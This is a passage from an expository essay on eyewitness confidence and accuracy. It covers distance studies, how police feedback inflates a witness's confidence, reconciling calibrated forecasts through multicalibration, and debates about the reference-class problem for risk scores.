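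Altman and Bland use this ratio for medical tests. Here it compares how often the culprit's face produces a match of x with how often an innocent face does. At the short distance, d′ was 1.73 and people called themselves sure when x reached 2.36, which gives a ratio of about 13. At the long distance, d′ fell to 1.20. The ratio would have dropped to about 8 if people had kept the same threshold, but they raised the threshold to 2.79, which gives about 14. Being sure was therefore about equally strong evidence at both distances.

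A larger experiment has since given similar results. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reanalysed data that Ayala and colleagues had collected from 6,230 people at five simulated distances, from 3 to 64 metres. When sure witnesses picked the suspect, they were right about 97% of the time overall and 89% at 64 metres. But sure witnesses picked the suspect only 33 times at 64 metres, compared with over 400 times at 3 metres, because distance mostly made people unsure.

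### Studies in which sure witnesses did worse

Lockamyeir and colleagues (2020) found a much larger fall in accuracy. Sure witnesses who picked the suspect were right about 97% of the time at 3 metres but only 63% at 20 metres. Wixted and Mickes reply that the 63% comes from just 19 identifications among 1,194 people, so a few careless participants could have produced it. But the experiment had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Mickes estimated the number of identifications of an innocent suspect by dividing the wrong picks by six. The seven or so mistaken identifications among their 19 therefore represent about 42 people who were sure and wrong, which weakens their reply.

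Davis and Peterson (2022), in *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship*, also found that confidence became a worse guide to accuracy at long distances, but not at moderate ones.

In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) showed a minor theft to 1,055 people through virtual-reality headsets, with the culprits in view for 6 or 34 seconds. Even those who had 34 seconds remembered the culprits poorly, and high confidence did not indicate high accuracy. However, only 213 participants were adults, and too few of those adults were sure for the researchers to plot their accuracy against their confidence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about adults who are sure. It provides more about children, and younger children tend to be overconfident.

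The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success. Moore and colleagues take "remarkably accurate" to mean at least 95%, so 89% at 64 metres would count as a failure. Wixted and Mickes point out that 89% is far above the 50% that guessing would give. Both sides accept that confidence must stop being informative once people can hardly see the culprit. They disagree about how bad the conditions have to be, and Wixted and Mickes say the evidence on extreme conditions doesn't settle it.

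### What the 97% leaves out

Police records raise a further difficulty because nobody knows for certain which suspects were guilty. Wixted and Mickes used a statistical model to estimate accuracy in 348 lineups run by the Houston police. The model estimated that witnesses who were sure would be about 97% accurate if half of the suspects were guilty, but it also estimated that only 35% actually were. When they tested the model on laboratory data with the answers hidden, it estimated the true share of guilty suspects fairly well.

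Giacona and colleagues (2021) had counted how often sure witnesses in the same police cases picked the suspect instead of a filler. The share was 87% after a good view and 71% after a poor one. Wixted and Mickes answer that in the laboratory, where the shares were similar (88% and 73%), suspect identifications were 98% and 96% accurate. When a fair lineup of six doesn't include the culprit, a witness who picks someone will pick a filler five times out of six on average, and the police know that fillers are innocent. So witnesses can make many mistakes without putting many innocent suspects in danger.

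This is a good answer on behalf of the courts, but it means that the 97% doesn't measure how often sure witnesses recognise the person they saw. The counts from Ayala and colleagues' experiment allow a comparison:

| Witness's confidence | Suspects picked who were guilty, if half the lineups contain the culprit | The same, if 35% do | All picks that were right, if half do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–60) | 79% | 67% | 31% |
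| Medium (70–80) | 90% | 83% | 52% |
| High (90–100) | 97% | 94% | 79% |

A juror needs one of the middle columns, because she knows that the witness picked the suspect. A person wondering whether to trust her own recognition of a face needs the last column, because she didn't see that face among fillers, people known to be innocent. At 64 metres, almost half of the sure picks were fillers.

In a showup, the police show a witness only one person. There are no fillers, so any mistaken identification falls on the suspect, and the procedure can also be suggestive. Wixted and Mickes put the accuracy of sure witnesses in showups at about 80%. In records from two American police agencies, *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) found that more confident witnesses tended to identify people who had stronger independent evidence against them, but witnesses at the highest level of confidence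 did no better than those one level below.

### After the officer says "well done"

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson told an American court that she was sure Ronald Cotton had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells point out that when Thompson first picked his photo, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her, and her confidence grew before the trial.

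Confidence is a useful guide only if witnesses who are right tend to be more confident than witnesses who are wrong. Praise can raise confidence in both groups. Suppose an officer praises all 100 witnesses in the opening example, and all the hesitant ones become sure. All 100 are now sure but only 60 are right, so the juror can't use confidence to tell which ones are right. If only half of the hesitant witnesses become sure, including half of those who are right and half of those who are wrong, then 39 of the 60 sure witnesses are right, or 65%.

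The officer might have good reasons for the praise, such as fingerprints. The witness's new confidence then carries some information, but that information comes from the fingerprints, so a juror who has already heard about them would count them twice by also relying on the confidence.

Learning about the officer's remark gives the juror an undercutting defeater for what the witness says in court, but the witness's first statement remains as informative as it was. According to Wixted and Wells, in most cases where DNA evidence later cleared someone an eyewitness had misidentified, the witness had at first picked that person with low confidence. Outside court, too, someone who wants to use her own confidence as evidence should note how sure she is before she asks her friends what they saw.

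### Two calibrated forecasts and one witness

When a confident witness saw the culprit from far away, the confidence suggests that the identification is accurate, but the distance suggests that it may not be. Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem, in which two good forecasting methods give different predictions about the same person.

Forecasts are calibrated if claims given an 80% chance come true 80% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. They are multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many overlapping groups, such as near witnesses, far witnesses, sure witnesses and hesitant ones.

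Suppose we have records of 200 identifications. One forecast uses only the witness's confidence, and the other uses only the distance.

| Witness | Right | Forecast from confidence | Forecast from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and sure | 45 of 50 (90%) | 80% | 80% |
| Near and hesitant | 35 of 50 (70%) | 40% | 80% |
| Far and sure | 35 of 50 (70%) | 80% | 40% |
| Far and hesitant | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40% | 40% |

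Both forecasts are calibrated. Of the 100 sure witnesses, 80 were right, as were 80 of the 100 near ones. The forecasts are also equally accurate by squared error, which averages 0.20 for each. But for Nora, who is sure and saw the culprit from far away, the confidence forecast gives 80% and the other gives 40%. Neither forecast is multicalibrated. For example, near witnesses' claims that get 80% from the confidence forecast are right 90% of the time.

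Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, proved that such a disagreement can't survive across many people if there is enough data. The argument goes like this:

1. Collect the cases in which one forecast is higher than the other by more than some margin.
2. The average forecasts for these cases also differ by more than that margin. Whatever the true frequency is, at least one forecast must miss it by more than half the margin.
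3. Count how many of these cases came true, and correct any forecast that missed.
4. Each correction of this kind lowers the forecast's squared error. The error can't go below zero, so after a limited number of rounds the forecasts nearly agree about nearly everyone.

For witnesses like Nora, the two forecasts are 40 points apart, so at least one must be wrong by 20 points or more. In the records, 70% of such witnesses were right, so the confidence forecast was 10 points too high and the distance forecast 30 points too low. Correcting both forecasts for these witnesses and for the near and hesitant ones lowers the forecasts' squared errors to 0.175.

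Forecasts that agree can still be wrong. After these corrections, both forecasts still give witnesses who were near and sure an 80% chance of being right, when 90% of them were. Checking calibration again would reveal that mistake, but the data can't reveal some others. In an example from Roth and colleagues, either every day has a 50% chance of rain, or God picked half of all days at random before time began and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. We couldn't tell which is true from any record of past weather.

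In 2025 Roth and Tolbert used this result to argue that making many predictions reduces the reference-class problem, though it doesn't solve the problem for a single prediction. People who share the data never have to end up with two equally well-supported methods that disagree substantially about a large part of a population. The amount of data required is modest. Leaving out constant factors, Roth and Tolbert's formula gives about 34,000 cases for forecasts that agree to within 5 percentage points for 95% of people.

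The corrected forecasts now agree about Nora, but in a larger population they may still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest that because there are so few of them, we can have a panel of experts review each case or give each person the benefit of the doubt. This is sensible policy for a hospital or a court, but it doesn't provide a probability for any of these people.

The method also helps somewhat in practice with the agent wearing tinted glasses in red light, which had an accuracy figure for each condition but none for both together. The agent should collect cases in which both conditions hold, since its two figures conflict there. This is feasible for an agent that will look at thousands of things, but not for the visitor who has just walked into the storeroom.

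### Whether Emily's score means what it seems to

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects to a common claim about risk scores, such as those that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. The claim is that if scores are calibrated within racial groups, a given score "means the same thing" for people of every race, and that this makes the scores fairer.

In Hu's example, Emily is white, female and 20 years old, and an algorithm gives her a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs for 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds, but for 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. The algorithm is calibrated within race and age, but that doesn't determine what the score means for Emily. We could know that race was the right group to check only if we already knew which reference class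 was right for her. And if we could find the right class for each person, we could use the outcome rate in that class and wouldn't need the scores.

Adding more groups doesn't fully answer the objection. Hu points out that only a perfect forecast can be calibrated within every group, because we can always define a group that contains just the cases where the forecast was wrong. Dutant and Olsson found a similar collapse in Beebe's theory. Hu accepts that multicalibration may make forecasts more accurate, but denies that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone.

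Hu's objection works well against the claim about fairness, but it is less worrying for someone who only wants the best estimate for Emily. Nobody can pick out the group of mistaken forecasts until the outcomes are known, so a forecaster can't be blamed for failing to use it. Of the four figures, 70% is the obvious one to use, because each of the others ignores something we know about her. The harder cases involve facts that nobody has tabulated, such as a disability that few people with her score share.

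In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that the reference-class problem is not a problem. On this view, every probability comes from a method that describes a situation, leaving out most of the facts, and turns the description into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably based on figures for women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks it was correct to call this her own risk, as long as we remember that another method could have given another number. Even two doctors who put her in the same reference class could get different numbers by consulting different tables.

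We should therefore choose a method that we expect to be calibrated on the cases we care about. Suppose someone loses 1 unit of comfort by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by being caught in the rain without one. She should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated at every percentage, she can work out in advance how much comfort she will lose over the year by following this policy, and no other cut-off will lose her less. She doesn't need to know whether Tuesday's 30% was the true probability of rain that day.

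This explains well why forecasts are useful to people who make the same kind of decision repeatedly. It helps less with a patient's single choice of cancer treatment, and Höltgen concedes that we can't simply assume calibration over a few grave decisions. Good calibration in the past gives the patient some reason to rely on the next forecast, and Höltgen suggests that she might also be more cautious than usual. Höltgen, like Hájek, gives good reasons to stop looking for the one true probability, but if two methods have good records on different sets of past patients, the patient still has to decide which set to go by.

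### What a person's confidence adds to one percept

Someone deciding whether to trust a single look can treat her confidence as a circumstance, like the light and the distance. Suppose a birdwatcher knows that 60% of her identifications at dusk are correct, and 90% of those she was sure of. If she is sure of this one, 90% is the better estimate of her chance of being right, provided she was sure before her companion agreed with her and the 90% comes from all her sure identifications at dusk, including those she later had to correct.

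But confidence helps only when bad conditions make the percept less clear. At dusk or at a great distance, a face or a bird looks blurred, and people can notice this and hesitate. Under the red lamps in the original storeroom, the 80 white balls look just as clearly red to the visitor as the 20 red ones, so without the storekeeper's warning she would be equally sure about all 100 and right about 20. Laboratory findings about confident witnesses at long distances therefore don't apply to every kind of reliability defeater.
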